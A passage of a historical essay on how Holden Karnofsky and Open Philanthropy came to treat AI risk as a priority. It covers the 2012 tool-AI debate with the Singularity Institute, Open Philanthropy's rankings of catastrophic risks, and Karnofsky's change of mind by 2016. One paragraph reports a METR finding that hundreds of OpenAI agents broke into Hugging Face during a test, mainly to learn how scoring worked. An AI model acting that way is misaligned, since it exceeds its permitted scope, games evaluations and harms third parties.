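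Yudkowsky also denied that tools were the normal form of software. A computer doesn't ask permission before it reallocates memory, and trading programs buy and sell shares in microseconds. He argued that people notice the programs that offer suggestions because those are the ones they interact with. He listed AI pioneers and science fiction writers who had thought about the problem without settling on tool AI, and considered it unfair to fault the institute for not addressing one proposal among so many.

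He argued that somebody had to work out whether tools were safer, and that this required the same specialists the institute wanted to recruit. He did not claim that tools were a bad idea. In response to the 90 percent chance of catastrophe, he asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that a hundred excellent experts would all miss something. He thought human values were complicated, but not infinitely so. He had never thought that a proof guaranteed safety, since researchers could prove the wrong thing.

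### Muehlhauser's reply

Muehlhauser read a draft of the critique before Karnofsky published it. He replied that the complaints were generally either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or incorrect but ones the institute had not yet clearly answered in its writing.

He then listed what had changed since the institute hired him in September 2011. It now had a strategic plan, a proper database of donors and monthly progress reports, and several people regularly checked its bank accounts. Many of the improvements came straight from a beginner's handbook on running a non-profit, and he blamed their earlier absence on "a gap in general rationality", not just a lack of money. When he became director and phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He wrote that when he started there as an intern in April 2011, he had felt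 uncomfortable suggesting that people donate.

In July he published a longer answer, *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012). He argued that the case for specialists did not depend on a sudden jump to AGI or on any particular design, because machines would eventually do most intellectual work however people built them. He also thought tools would not be enough, because six careful teams might build tools and a seventh could still build an agent that destroyed the world. He argued that AI deserved priority over other threats to humanity because a Friendly AI could help prevent them, while preventing engineered diseases, for example, would not reduce the risk from AI.

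In the comments, a reader said an accounting student had told him never to give to a charity without audited accounts. Muehlhauser confirmed that the institute had none and said he was hiring a bookkeeper to get the records ready for an audit. Yudkowsky said the board had disclosed the theft even though it expected donors to punish the institute for doing so. Another reader thought the institute's claim to be exceptionally good at turning money into safety was extraordinary and needed extraordinary evidence. Yudkowsky answered that a claim with huge consequences isn't necessarily improbable, and gave global warming as an example.

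### What Karnofsky conceded

Karnofsky conceded that several of his criticisms were weaker if the institute's mission was to reduce AI risk in any way it could, rather than to build or design a Friendly AI. But he thought a group with such a broad mission needed a more impressive record, because it gave donors less to check. The institute's essays and conferences did not satisfy him. In his discussion with Yudkowsky, he also found it plausible that programmers would have to build AGI very differently from ordinary software.

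He did not change his mind on most other points. He still thought the institute's approach was more dangerous than ordinary software development, and that even if tools turned out to be no safer, someone might find another method that was safer. He did not accept that preventing extinction should outweigh every other consideration for people who want to help humanity. He also compared the institute with every charity asking for donations, whereas Muehlhauser compared it with other groups working on AI.

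The two sides were still talking in October 2013, when Karnofsky, Amodei and the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Karnofsky opened by admitting that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often told each other that MIRI was following a bad strategy. He added that he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why.

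### How the objections have aged

In hindsight, the weakest part of Karnofsky's case was his expectation that AGI would naturally take the form of a tool. In 2011, seven months after Google announced that it was testing self-driving cars, he told Tallinn that connecting Google Maps to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, writes that Karnofsky apparently introduced the idea of tool AI, but notes that even a system that answers questions has a use for actions, because it can make the world easier to predict by changing it.

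Language models did look rather like tools at first, because a model on its own only produces text. Developers then made agents by adding a program that carries out the model's instructions and feeds back the results, much like Tallinn's "master" program. Tallinn was also right that developers would use early systems as programmers. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. In August 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and METR judged that they did so mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

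The attack supports Karnofsky's claim that agents are more dangerous than tools, even though he misjudged how readily people would build them. He was also wrong about how machines would learn. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself superhuman chess from the rules alone, and today's language models learned from large amounts of text rather than from a human theory of prediction. Nobody wrote out these systems' reasoning step by step, so Yudkowsky's warning that people might be unable to check a machine's explanations looks more accurate than Karnofsky's hope that a machine would display its workings transparently.

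Karnofsky's views on testing held up better. Companies have developed AI by trying out one system after another, as he recommended, rather than relying on a single proof of safety. Useful but limited systems came first, as he expected. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of how helpful they are, which blurs the line between intelligence and helpfulness much as he suggested. But he was far too confident that the question of Friendly goals would turn out not to matter. By 2016, he considered unintended goals one of the two main dangers of AI.

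The merit of Karnofsky's criticisms of the Singularity Institute was clear at the time, since its own director accepted many of them at once. They were good reasons not to fund the organisation in 2012, but they were not evidence about whether the danger from AI was real or whether a funder could find someone better to work on it.

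## How did Open Philanthropy compare global catastrophic risks before AI came first?

Karnofsky's 2012 objections were mainly to one organisation, and he kept global catastrophic risks on his list of promising causes. By the end of 2015, he and his colleagues had studied about ten of these risks. They published rankings in June 2014 and early 2015, and both put pandemics and other biological threats first. AI ranked third in 2014 and tied for second with several other risks in 2015.

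### Why a charity evaluator turned to catastrophes

Natural catastrophes look like a poor cause by the measure GiveWell applied to charities. *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (Berger 2014) put their average toll at perhaps hundreds or thousands of deaths a year, while lead poisoning causes more than a million. But Berger thought new technologies could make a catastrophe much more likely than nature does. A donor who counts future people, as Tuna wanted to, could also rate even a very unlikely catastrophe above a common disease. Beckstead said a major reason for Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophes was that they could damage civilisation's long-term course.

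Open Philanthropy's staff believed that economic development generally makes life better. The most worrying counterpoint, according to the organization's *Possible global catastrophic risks*, was that people's growing power over their environment and growing dependence on one another might also expose them to bigger disasters.

Hardly anyone had a reason to pay to prevent global catastrophes. Berger thought that insurers and rich countries' governments, which guard against many other dangers, largely ignored catastrophes because they seemed so unlikely. Much of the benefit of preventing one would go to future generations, who can't hold today's institutions to account. The rest would be spread across so many living people that no group had much reason to lobby for prevention. Rob Reich, a member of GiveWell's board, had argued that philanthropy suits this kind of work because foundations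 can wait a long time for results.

Global catastrophic risks looked weakest on tractability. People have little experience of such catastrophes and may have to handle one correctly the first time, and a funder would struggle to tell whether its grants had made any difference. GiveWell had avoided such work largely for this reason. The problem was still unsolved, but Berger tentatively decided that the high stakes and the lack of other funders outweighed it.

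### Asteroids and volcanoes

By June 2014 staff had published short studies of climate change, asteroids, volcanic eruptions, nuclear weapons, antibiotic resistance, geomagnetic storms and biosecurity (pandemics, bioterrorism and dangerous biological research). They had looked more deeply at geoengineering, large-scale intervention in the climate to counter global warming. Beckstead had studied shelters that might help survivors rebuild. Staff later looked at food security and at atomically precise manufacturing, a proposed way of building things atom by atom. Berger admitted that the search was far from comprehensive. Staff often picked a risk because they suspected other donors were neglecting it, or because someone they knew had suggested it.

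Asteroids were the easiest risk to assess. A 2010 report by the U.S. National Research Council put the chance of an impact that might cause a global catastrophe at one in 700,000 a year, or about one in 7,000 a century. NASA had already found 93 percent of the asteroids large enough to do this, and none of those would hit the earth in the next few centuries. The remaining risk came from the other 7 percent and was about one in 100,000 for the next century. Comets, which are harder to detect, might add about the same amount of risk.

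Volcanoes were probably more dangerous. Berger believed that eruptions large enough to cause major crop failures happen at most once in 10,000 years, a chance of less than 1 percent a century, though published estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. Nobody could prevent an eruption, and scientists could predict one only to a limited extent, so he saw little for a funder to do.

Berger concluded that natural risks were generally smaller than man-made ones, partly because humans have survived for several hundred thousand years. If our species had faced a 10 percent chance of extinction every 10,000 years, its chance of lasting 300,000 years would have been 0.9^30, or about 4 percent. The natural risk is therefore probably lower than 10 percent per 10,000 years, which is itself only about 0.1 percent a century. When a commenter on GiveWell's blog asked whether the same argument showed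 that people were unlikely to destroy themselves, Berger said it did not, because nuclear weapons and other such technologies are far younger than the species.

The argument works better for extinction than for the end of industrial civilisation, which Open Philanthropy also counted as a catastrophe, because industrial civilisation has existed for only a few centuries. Earlier humans could survive an event that would ruin a society dependent on electricity, and Berger acknowledged that some natural risks might be new because modern infrastructure is vulnerable to them.

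### David Roodman and the solar storms

Geomagnetic storms are the clearest example. An explosion on the sun can throw out a cloud of magnetised gas. If the cloud hits the earth, it disturbs the planet's magnetic field and drives abnormal currents through long power lines. These currents can overheat the transformers at either end. In March 1989 a storm blacked out most of Québec, but engineers restored 83 percent of the power within nine hours.

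John Kappenman, a consultant, told GiveWell that each year had between a one in 200 and a one in 100 chance of a geomagnetic storm that could leave the whole world without electricity for years. Factories would have to replace hundreds of large transformers during the blackout. According to GiveWell's *Geomagnetic Storms* (2015), staff guessed in May 2014, with little confidence, that he was exaggerating. Late that year they commissioned Roodman to find out.

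Roodman concentrated on the chance of another storm like the "Carrington event" of 1859, apparently the largest since the industrial revolution. The best-known estimate, by the astronomer Peter Riley, was 12 percent per decade. Roodman explained in *Geomagnetic Storms* (2015) that Riley had assumed storms follow a power law, which makes very large ones fairly common. Suppose 1,000 storms exceed 100 on the standard index of magnetic disturbance. About eight will exceed 800 if the number halves with every further 100 points, but 125 will if it halves only when the index doubles, as in a power law.

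Roodman did not assume either pattern. He used extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that describes how quickly rare events become rarer as they get larger, and looked for the curve that best fitted the record. He found 373 storms between 1957 and 2014, an average of 64.6 per decade. The largest, in 1989, measured 589, and researchers put the 1859 storm at about 850. If p is the chance that any one storm reaches 850, the chance of at least one in a decade is:

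1 − (1 − p)^64.6

A power law made p about 0.3 percent, but it fitted the largest storms badly. The best-fitting curve made p about 0.005 percent.

| Estimate of another 1859-size storm | Chance per decade | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Riley, 2012 | 12% | None given |
| Roodman's version of Riley's method, 2015 | 17.6% | 9.4–31.8% |
| Roodman, 2015 | 0.33% | 0.0–4.0% |
| Roodman, 2017 | 0.70% | 0.0–11.6% |

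Roodman thought 0.33 percent looked a bit low, because it implied only about a 6.6 percent chance of such a storm in the 200 years since the industrial revolution, and there had been one. He also worried that his methods assumed a large sample, when the record contained very few big storms. He tested several alternatives on millions of simulated data sets. In *Updating My Risk Estimate for the Geomagnetic “Big One”* (2017), he doubled his best estimate and nearly tripled its upper limit, which almost reached Riley's 12 percent.

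A big storm would also have to destroy many transformers. Roodman (2015), in *The risk of geomagnetic storms to the grid*, noted that the 1859 storm was less than twice as strong as recent ones, which had damaged only a few. He put the chance of a catastrophe at well under 1 percent per decade, but thought the danger deserved more attention because so little research existed on how transformers respond. He also found a probable mistake in Kappenman's worst case, which applied an extreme reading from one Swedish town to a band across the United States. The reading itself may have been double the true value.

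The study made GiveWell more confident that Kappenman had overstated the danger. Early in 2015, before Roodman finished, staff had placed storms in their second tier and said they might fund research on protecting power grids. Karnofsky did not include storms among the major focus areas he named for 2016. Roodman had not examined ways to limit the damage, so his report did little to help staff judge what a grant could achieve.

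### The ranking of June 2014

Berger looked for risks that could change the course of civilisation and had attracted very little philanthropic money. He also wanted the chance of such harm to be reasonably high, perhaps 1 percent or more over the next 50 to 100 years. Nuclear weapons could do as much damage as anything on his list, but other donors already spent tens of millions of dollars a year on reducing that risk. American donors spent hundreds of millions a year on climate change. He knew of no other catastrophic risk that received more than single-digit millions.

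Biosecurity came first because it combined a credible present danger, especially from flu, with a more speculative one from engineered pathogens. The U.S. government spent about $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012, but Berger knew of only one American foundation working in the field. He thought private money might influence how the government spent its much larger budget.

Geoengineering came second. It might offer a cheap and fast response if climate change turned out much worse than expected, but it might also start conflicts, since even a small country could afford to try it alone. Staff could find only about $10 million a year in funding for it worldwide. Some people feared that research would weaken support for cutting emissions, but Berger considered this relatively unlikely.

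Berger put AI third and wasn't sure it belonged there. He was inclined to defer to experts, and most academic AI researchers did not seem to think the rapid development of powerful autonomous agents posed a substantial risk. But he had never seen a rigorous public assessment that justified their lack of concern, and he thought it might be worth paying for one even if it proved them right. He expected AI to receive less money than biosecurity or geoengineering.

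Karnofsky added a note that he found AI considerably more promising than Berger did. He accepted that there were reasons to think little useful preparation was possible yet, but he thought the stakes could justify the work even if it had a fairly low chance of making a difference. The staff were trying to learn why so few people were working on the problem. Researchers might have "justified confidence that action is not needed now", or they might be neglecting something useful. Karnofsky guessed that they were neglecting something useful, and he hoped to make AI a priority if he was right.

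In the comments, Beckstead objected to Berger's summary of expert opinion. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers, and 29 had replied. Their median answers gave a 5 percent chance that AI would advance from human level to superintelligence within two years, and a 10 percent chance that superintelligence would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Multiplying the two gives 0.5 percent, which Beckstead regarded as a substantial risk.

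Berger trusted the survey less because so few people had answered it, and gave more weight to a sceptical panel that a leading association of AI researchers had organised in 2008–09. He also suspected that people dislike giving odds of 1,000 to one, even on things they consider very unlikely. Beckstead replied that the panel's organisers might have been less worried than their colleagues, and that the panel might have described a 5 or 10 percent chance as "low".

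### The ranking of early 2015

By early 2015 the staff had dropped their plan to commit to a few causes in advance. They drew up a longer list of causes and looked for an outstanding person to hire or grant to make in any of them. According to GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update*, they aimed to be close to at least one "big bet" (a full-time hire or a grant of at least $5 million) within six months.

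| Risk | Berger's view, June 2014 | Staff ranking, early 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | First | First; find a full-time specialist |
| Geoengineering | Second | Second tier |
| AI | Third, with staff divided | Second tier |
| Geomagnetic storms | Not a leading contender | Second tier, while Roodman finished his study |
| Work that addresses several risks at once | Not ranked | Second tier |
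| Nuclear weapons, volcanoes, asteroids | Not leading contenders | Lower priority |

The staff considered biosecurity risks the most threatening, with the possible exception of AI. Biosecurity remained a higher priority than AI largely for practical reasons. Staff were fairly convinced that a funder could improve the world's preparations for a pandemic, and there were many governments and organisations to work with. They thought such a complicated field needed a specialist. Few people worked on AI risk, and Elon Musk had just committed $10 million to research on it, so staff weren't sure what would be left for them to fund.

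The staff had become much surer that AI mattered after a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, which they called "a major update." After the conference, a wide range of experts signed an open letter recommending research to keep AI safe and beneficial. The staff now described the cause as highly important and worthy of investment.

### The AI investigation

Karnofsky and his colleagues began by asking why computer scientists had given so little attention to the arguments about AI risk. In February 2014 they interviewed Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and in April they spoke to Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University. They paused the investigation when they heard about the Puerto Rico conference, and sent Lempel and Steinhardt to attend.

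In August 2015 Karnofsky and his colleagues published a shallow investigation of risks from advanced AI. They thought it plausible that machines would be able to do many or even all human intellectual tasks this century. Many researchers surveyed by the Future of Humanity Institute had given a 10 percent chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs within ten years. Open Philanthropy's staff had not checked these judgements and were unsure how much weight to give them.

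They described the same two dangers that Karnofsky stressed in 2016, accidents and misuse. One of their examples of an accident was the imaginary machine in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that turns the earth into paperclips. On misuse, Amodei thought AI could upset nuclear deterrence if one country expected another to gain a large advantage from it, and suggested this might be among the most serious and least studied of the risks.

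The staff also listed reasons for doubt. Losing control would seem to require a machine with very broad abilities that chose and carried out its own actions. More limited systems might come first and change the world so much that the original danger no longer applied, as Karnofsky had argued in 2012. Progress might also be slow enough to give people time to react, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to go from competing with the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone.

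They concluded that "extreme uncertainty" favoured preparing, because the danger was plausible and the stakes were so large. Amodei and Steinhardt suggested research on building systems that learn what people value, so that programmers don't have to write it all down. They also suggested making systems better at recognising when their predictions might be wrong, easier for people to understand and more reliable in unfamiliar conditions. The staff recognised that if advanced AI was decades away, later researchers might do the most important work anyway and make early efforts redundant. They thought it was too early to campaign for regulation.

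They answered Karnofsky's question by saying that the lack of work probably came from neglect. They had asked senior researchers for good arguments against preparing, and had read a long online discussion of Bostrom's book in which many scientists dismissed the danger. They found most objections unconvincing. Many critics imagined a conscious machine with hostile feelings, whereas Russell and Bostrom feared a machine that would faithfully pursue the wrong goal.

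The staff's use of the open letter was less persuasive. They weren't sure whether the signatories were worried about losing control of advanced AI. If they were, the staff saw a reason to take the danger more seriously. If they weren't, the staff thought that signing without comment showed a lack of attention to the question, which also concerned them. So the letter counted in favour of funding AI work whatever the signatories believed. Weak objections and careless signatures are good evidence that few experts had examined the problem, but much weaker evidence that the problem was real.

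The demand for grants was a more direct sign that money could be useful. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico conference, used Musk's gift to invite research proposals. It received more than 300 applications for a total of nearly $100 million. Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million to the programme. Even if the institute had spent all of Musk's $10 million at once, the combined sum would have covered only about a ninth of the requests.

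That left plenty of room for another funder, but the number of applications is an uncertain guide to how much could be done about catastrophic risk. The institute had invited proposals on a wide range of subjects, including legal liability, the ethics of self-driving cars and the future of the labour market, so researchers could apply without believing that AI might threaten civilisation.

Open Philanthropy also commissioned Dewey to survey the field and hired him on a trial basis. At the start of the year, the staff's highest priority had been to hire a biosecurity specialist, but the first three program officers they hired for particular causes included Dewey and nobody for biosecurity. By then they rated AI and biosecurity as the two most serious risks on their list, though they still found opportunities in AI harder to evaluate.

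### Was the comparison fair?

Open Philanthropy probably ranked asteroids correctly. Even if Berger had underestimated the remaining risk a hundredfold, it would have been only about 0.1 percent a century, well below the 1 percent he was looking for. Volcanoes are a closer case, because his upper limit for a major eruption was just under 1 percent a century, higher than the 0.5 percent that Beckstead derived from the survey of AI researchers. But an eruption that ruined harvests would be much less likely to end civilisation than the outcome the researchers were asked about, and Beckstead thought his estimate was more likely to understate their concern than to overstate it.

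Open Philanthropy tested risk estimates more strictly when it had good data. Roodman could show that a 12 percent estimate for a giant storm was probably far too high because he had almost six decades of measurements. Nobody could check estimates of AI risk this way. The staff's public list of priorities described one scenario as "somewhat conjunctive". When a reader asked what that meant, Karnofsky replied that the scenario required more than one fairly specific thing to happen, which made it less likely. He added that for the most uncertain risks, the staff had little other basis for comparing likelihoods.

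This method gives only a very rough answer for AI. Suppose losing control of AI requires four things: machines with very broad abilities, a design that lets them act on their own, a harmful goal, and enough power to overcome human resistance. If each has a 50 percent chance, given that the earlier ones hold, the risk is about 6 percent. If each has a 20 percent chance, the risk is 0.16 percent. Both sets of guesses would have been defensible in 2015, but only the first passes Berger's 1 percent test.

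The staff also measured neglect inconsistently. Berger counted NASA's work as a reason to consider asteroids crowded, but he largely set aside the government's $5 billion when he judged biosecurity. Private donors can do things that governments can't, which was a reason to discount the biosecurity spending, but it applies to asteroids too. A reader pointed out that any cause looks neglected if a funder divides it finely enough. Geoengineering counted as neglected even though climate change as a whole did not. Berger replied that none of the big climate funders worked on geoengineering or seemed likely to start.

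Among the lower-ranked risks, nuclear weapons had the strongest case for a higher ranking. Berger thought they could do as much harm as his top three risks, and they already existed. He ranked them lower because other donors were funding work on the problem, but in June 2014 he still listed as an open question whether that funding had gaps. Staff investigated again before the next ranking and found few good opportunities that nobody was funding.

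While the project was still GiveWell Labs, Open Philanthropy's staff warned that they would take their intuitions into account and did not expect to formalise their decisions fully any time soon. Most of the people they could find who compared catastrophic risks were connected to effective altruism, where concern about AI was already common. They had thought about the subject more than almost anyone else, but their views were not a very independent check on how AI ranked among the risks.

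## What changed Karnofsky's mind between 2012 and 2016?

Karnofsky changed his mind about AI risk mainly because he changed his view of why most AI experts weren't worried about it. In 2012 he assumed they had good reasons. By early 2015 he thought that most AI experts had never looked into the danger. He explained the change in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), which he published four months after making the case for the new priority, and in the longer Open Philanthropy document it draws on.

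### The argument from silence

In 2007, Karnofsky first heard about the *value alignment problem*, which is how to make a powerful AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. He accepted that such systems were possible and that they might not share human values. But he felt unqualified to judge MIRI's ideas, so he looked at who endorsed them. Hardly anyone with relevant expertise did, and he considered this the most important fact about MIRI.

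Karnofsky reasoned that the more important a topic is, the more likely it is to have a community of experts with recognisable credentials. MIRI's staff didn't seem to be those experts, and the people who might be weren't endorsing MIRI. He concluded that these people probably had strong counterarguments and couldn't be bothered to explain them. Many of the people he spoke to found the idea silly, which he also took as a warning.

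In 2011 Karnofsky thought he had found the missing counterargument. None of MIRI's supporters could explain to his satisfaction why an advanced AI would be an agent rather than a tool, and his friends in technical fields often found the idea of AI as a tool intuitive. So the tool argument in his 2012 critique was both an objection to MIRI and his best guess at what the experts were thinking.

By 2015 Karnofsky had a different explanation: no academic field was responsible for studying the question. The risks from advanced AI involve both technical and social problems, have little to do with any problem people can already see, and don't belong to any branch of computer science. A researcher could have an excellent career without ever thinking about them. Karnofsky decided that nobody clearly qualified as an expert, and that nobody he knew of had thought harder about the subject than MIRI's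 staff and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

### From San Francisco to Puerto Rico

Karnofsky's view began to shift when GiveWell moved to San Francisco in 2013 and he met more people who worked on AI. He got the impression that his friends' colleagues had little interest in MIRI's concerns, or didn't want to discuss them for fear of seeming unserious, but didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing them. This was second-hand evidence from a small circle. By June 2014 he guessed that AI researchers had neglected the problem, while Berger was still inclined to defer to them.

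Karnofsky's "most dramatic update" came from the reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* later that year. He had skimmed the book before it came out and found its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead it got a lot of favourable attention, including from public figures, and friends told him many of its points were new to their colleagues. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a value alignment problem.

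Russell's support was less of a surprise than Karnofsky's account suggests, because GiveWell already knew his view before the book made it much better known. GiveWell had interviewed him in February 2014, and in June Berger named him alongside MIRI as someone who wanted work on powerful autonomous agents to start immediately.

Karnofsky also paid attention to the book's critics. He and his colleagues found a discussion on Edge.org, a website where scientists debate big ideas, largely unconvincing. They considered it broadly representative of the arguments they had seen against worrying about AI. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier opened the discussion with *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), in which he argued that people were adding a religious story about superior beings to a useful branch of engineering. He asked readers to imagine cheap, printable drones that kill people. He thought it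 would hardly matter whether terrorists or an AI controlled them, because the danger would come from the drones, and society would have to find a way to stop them spreading in either case.

Lanier had a point about weapons, but he didn't answer Bostrom's argument that a capable machine might gather resources, including ones people need, to achieve a harmless-sounding goal. Lanier dismissed the idea of an AI running the drones partly because no existing program was good enough, which was true in 2014 but was weak evidence about later decades.

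Russell replied to another contributor, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had suggested that such machines might be centuries away. He opened with a story from September 1933, which LessWrong readers shared. The physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "the merest moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an authority can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but not how often that happens.

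The Edge discussion was a poor test of whether AI researchers had strong counterarguments. Only a few of the 18 people who responded to Lanier had made their careers in AI, and the others included physicists, a geneticist and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The editor asked each of them for at most 500 words. MIRI's staff wrote in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) that some of the participants probably hadn't had time to read *Superintelligence*. If so, their replies are evidence that people weren't engaging with the book, but we can't learn much from them about what a well-informed critic would have said.

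Karnofsky noticed that none of the AI researchers he read used his tool argument. He had thought it might explain their silence, so he now doubted that it was important at all. The idea still occurred to outsiders. In a separate comment on the general LessWrong thread where Russell's reply had appeared, a reader asked why an AI should have goals of its own when an ordinary computer simply responds to its user.

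In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held the conference in Puerto Rico that had led Open Philanthropy to pause its investigation. Tallinn helped pay for it. The scientific organising committee included all three founders of the AI company DeepMind, Russell, and the research directors of Google and Microsoft, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). After an overview, there was one long session on each of four subjects: economics, how and when people might create human-level AI, a possible "intelligence explosion", and law and ethics. Bostrom, Tallinn and Elon Musk spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky was on its panel.

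Karnofsky wasn't there and relied on reports from people who were. The organisers kept journalists out and barred participants from sharing anyone's remarks without permission. This probably made the discussion more honest, but outsiders can't check what Karnofsky's colleagues heard. The participants also weren't a fair sample of AI researchers, since they included Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Bostrom, Vassar and Dewey, who had all worried about AI for years.

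The open letter that followed got impressive support. By 11 January, more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed, including the president of the main association of AI researchers, according to a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk (*Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, 2015). A day later, the news report *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) reported that hundreds of scientists and entrepreneurs had signed.

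Open Philanthropy became more cautious about the letter. In early 2015 its staff thought it fairly clear that a wide variety of experts saw real risks worth preparing for, but by August they were less sure what the signatories had meant. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that he had never taken such a broad letter as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. But everything he knew, including the private reports from Puerto Rico, had convinced him that he had been wrong to expect strong hidden counterarguments to them.

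### What he learned about the machines

Most of this evidence was about people's opinions. Karnofsky also learned more about two techniques that excited AI researchers and were directly relevant to the danger.

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to earn more. This produces a program that acts, often without a separate step in which it predicts a plan's results and reports them to a person. Karnofsky's imaginary Google Maps AGI had such a step. In *deep learning*, a program adjusts a very large set of numbers until it gives good answers. Nobody writes out the program's reasoning, and it is very hard to work out from the numbers.

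In 2012 Karnofsky knew that agents might be easier to build than tools and that a machine's reasoning might be hard to read, but he thought both were unlikely. The success of these techniques made both look more likely, though he still thought the tool approach had some potential. This is the strongest part of his case because it didn't depend on who agreed with whom. It weakened his main alternative to MIRI's view, but it couldn't show how likely a catastrophe was.

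By early 2015 he considered the value alignment problem a real risk, but he wasn't sure it was a good cause. The book, the letter and Musk's gift might have convinced other donors too, in which case the cause would no longer be neglected. During 2015, the work on the Future of Life Institute's proposals and Dewey's survey made the cause look better to him, as did his new belief that transformative AI might come sooner than he had thought.

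### Trusting effective altruists

Some of the people who introduced Karnofsky to AI risk had known him since 2007, before anyone used the term "effective altruism". They included Vassar and Carl Shulman, who later became a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They pointed him to an essay of about five pages in which Bostrom argues that anyone who wants to do the most good should try to minimise existential risk. When Karnofsky tried such arguments on his friends, they generally found them "crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly".

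He liked these people's blunt, explicit way of arguing, but he distrusted himself for liking it. They had few achievements that impressed him, and some seemed difficult to work with. He tried to become more like people who had accomplished a lot, and expected this to make him less interested in the community's views.

Karnofsky later found that successful people were often too busy to think carefully about the questions that interested him, or had trained themselves to think about other things. When he got to know the staff of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute better, he found that they usually tried to show that an important scenario had at least a 1 or 10 percent chance, and rarely relied on tiny probabilities. Shulman particularly impressed him by reading research as critically as GiveWell did. The movement's organisations also lasted longer than he had expected, and MIRI became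 better run.

Karnofsky also noticed that most of the causes that excited effective altruists, including farm animal welfare and biosecurity, did well on Open Philanthropy's own criteria. He took this as evidence of the effective altruists' good judgement, though it is weaker evidence because the people applying the criteria largely shared the movement's values. In 2016 Open Philanthropy began looking for grants it could make to help the movement grow, with Beckstead in charge.

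### Success without feedback

The other broad change was in Karnofsky's view of *feedback loops*, in which people try something, see how it goes, adjust it and try again. In 2007 he thought nobody could reason their way to a good plan without them. This was one reason he founded GiveWell, since he believed most charities had no good way of learning whether they were helping. Work on AI risk seemed an extreme case of this problem, because its supporters had little besides their own arguments for judging whether they were right.

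In GiveWell's research on past philanthropy, Karnofsky found more impressive successes than he had expected. Many had turned out largely as their funders had planned, with little trial and error. In his spare time he read more widely and found similar cases. Bell Labs and Xerox PARC, two corporate laboratories, had produced valuable inventions with very little competition or accountability. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who died in 1832, had used simple logic to reach conclusions that shocked people then but look sensible now, such as that women should have equal rights and that homosexual acts should not be crimes. The chemist Svante Arrhenius had worked on the greenhouse effect long before most people worried about it.

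Karnofsky looked for famous scientists who had been badly wrong outside their own subjects and found some, but fewer than he expected. He thought survivorship bias couldn't fully explain this, since many scientists had been right several times, sometimes in different fields. But he had kept no good records of his search. He was also mostly reading about people whom historians remember for being right, so he was unlikely to come across someone who reasoned as simply and boldly as Bentham but got everything wrong.

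Karnofsky gave up only part of his old view. He still thought it unwise to bet on an idea merely because it seemed logical and had no obvious flaws, and he thought effective altruists paid too little attention to feedback. But he now thought a simple argument with a shocking conclusion deserved serious attention until someone found a flaw in it.

Karnofsky also drew three lessons about promising but strange causes. He would be less ready to treat a lack of expert support as evidence that an argument was wrong. He would give more weight to arguments that the relevant people in effective altruism took seriously. And he would spend more time investigating ideas that sounded "wacky", and would need less proof that experts were ignoring them rather than rejecting them. However, a funder who follows the second lesson will tend to share the movement's mistakes.

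### Was the new explanation better supported?

Silence alone can't show which explanation was right, because experts would have been equally silent whether they had never considered the danger or had privately refuted it. *Superintelligence* gave them a reason to speak up. Suppose someone was 70 percent sure that experts had a strong counterargument, and thought that such an argument, if it existed, had a one in four chance of staying hidden even after a famous book had started a public debate. When no strong counterargument appeared, their confidence would fall under Bayes's rule to (0.7 × 0.25) / (0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3), or about 37 percent. If the chance of its staying hidden was three in four, because the debate was short and few experts joined in, their confidence would fall only to about 64 percent.

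Karnofsky's evidence therefore favoured his new explanation, but its strength depends on how well the debate tested the experts. He also had to decide for himself that the critics were unconvincing, although in 2007 he had felt unqualified to judge the subject. If no critic counts as an expert, it is too easy to attribute every objection to a failure to engage. People who had thought longest about AI risk were also likely to be worried about it, since those who decided it was unimportant would usually have moved on.

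The history of the idea fits either explanation. Pinker writes that Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned long ago about what people now call the value alignment problem. Pinker places this warning in a tradition of "tech prophecy", dark predictions of punishment for the faults of the age. Karnofsky could reply that a famous scientist had raised the problem but no field had taken it up.

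Some of the endorsements that Karnofsky had once wanted came later. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2020), on the blog Slate Star Codex, treated Russell's book *Human Compatible* as proof that top scientists now considered AI safety worth writing about. It half-jokingly cited the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a distinguished, elderly scientist who says something is possible is almost certainly right. If Karnofsky had kept requiring such endorsements, he might still have reached the same cause, but years later and with more funders already there.

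### Friends and housemates

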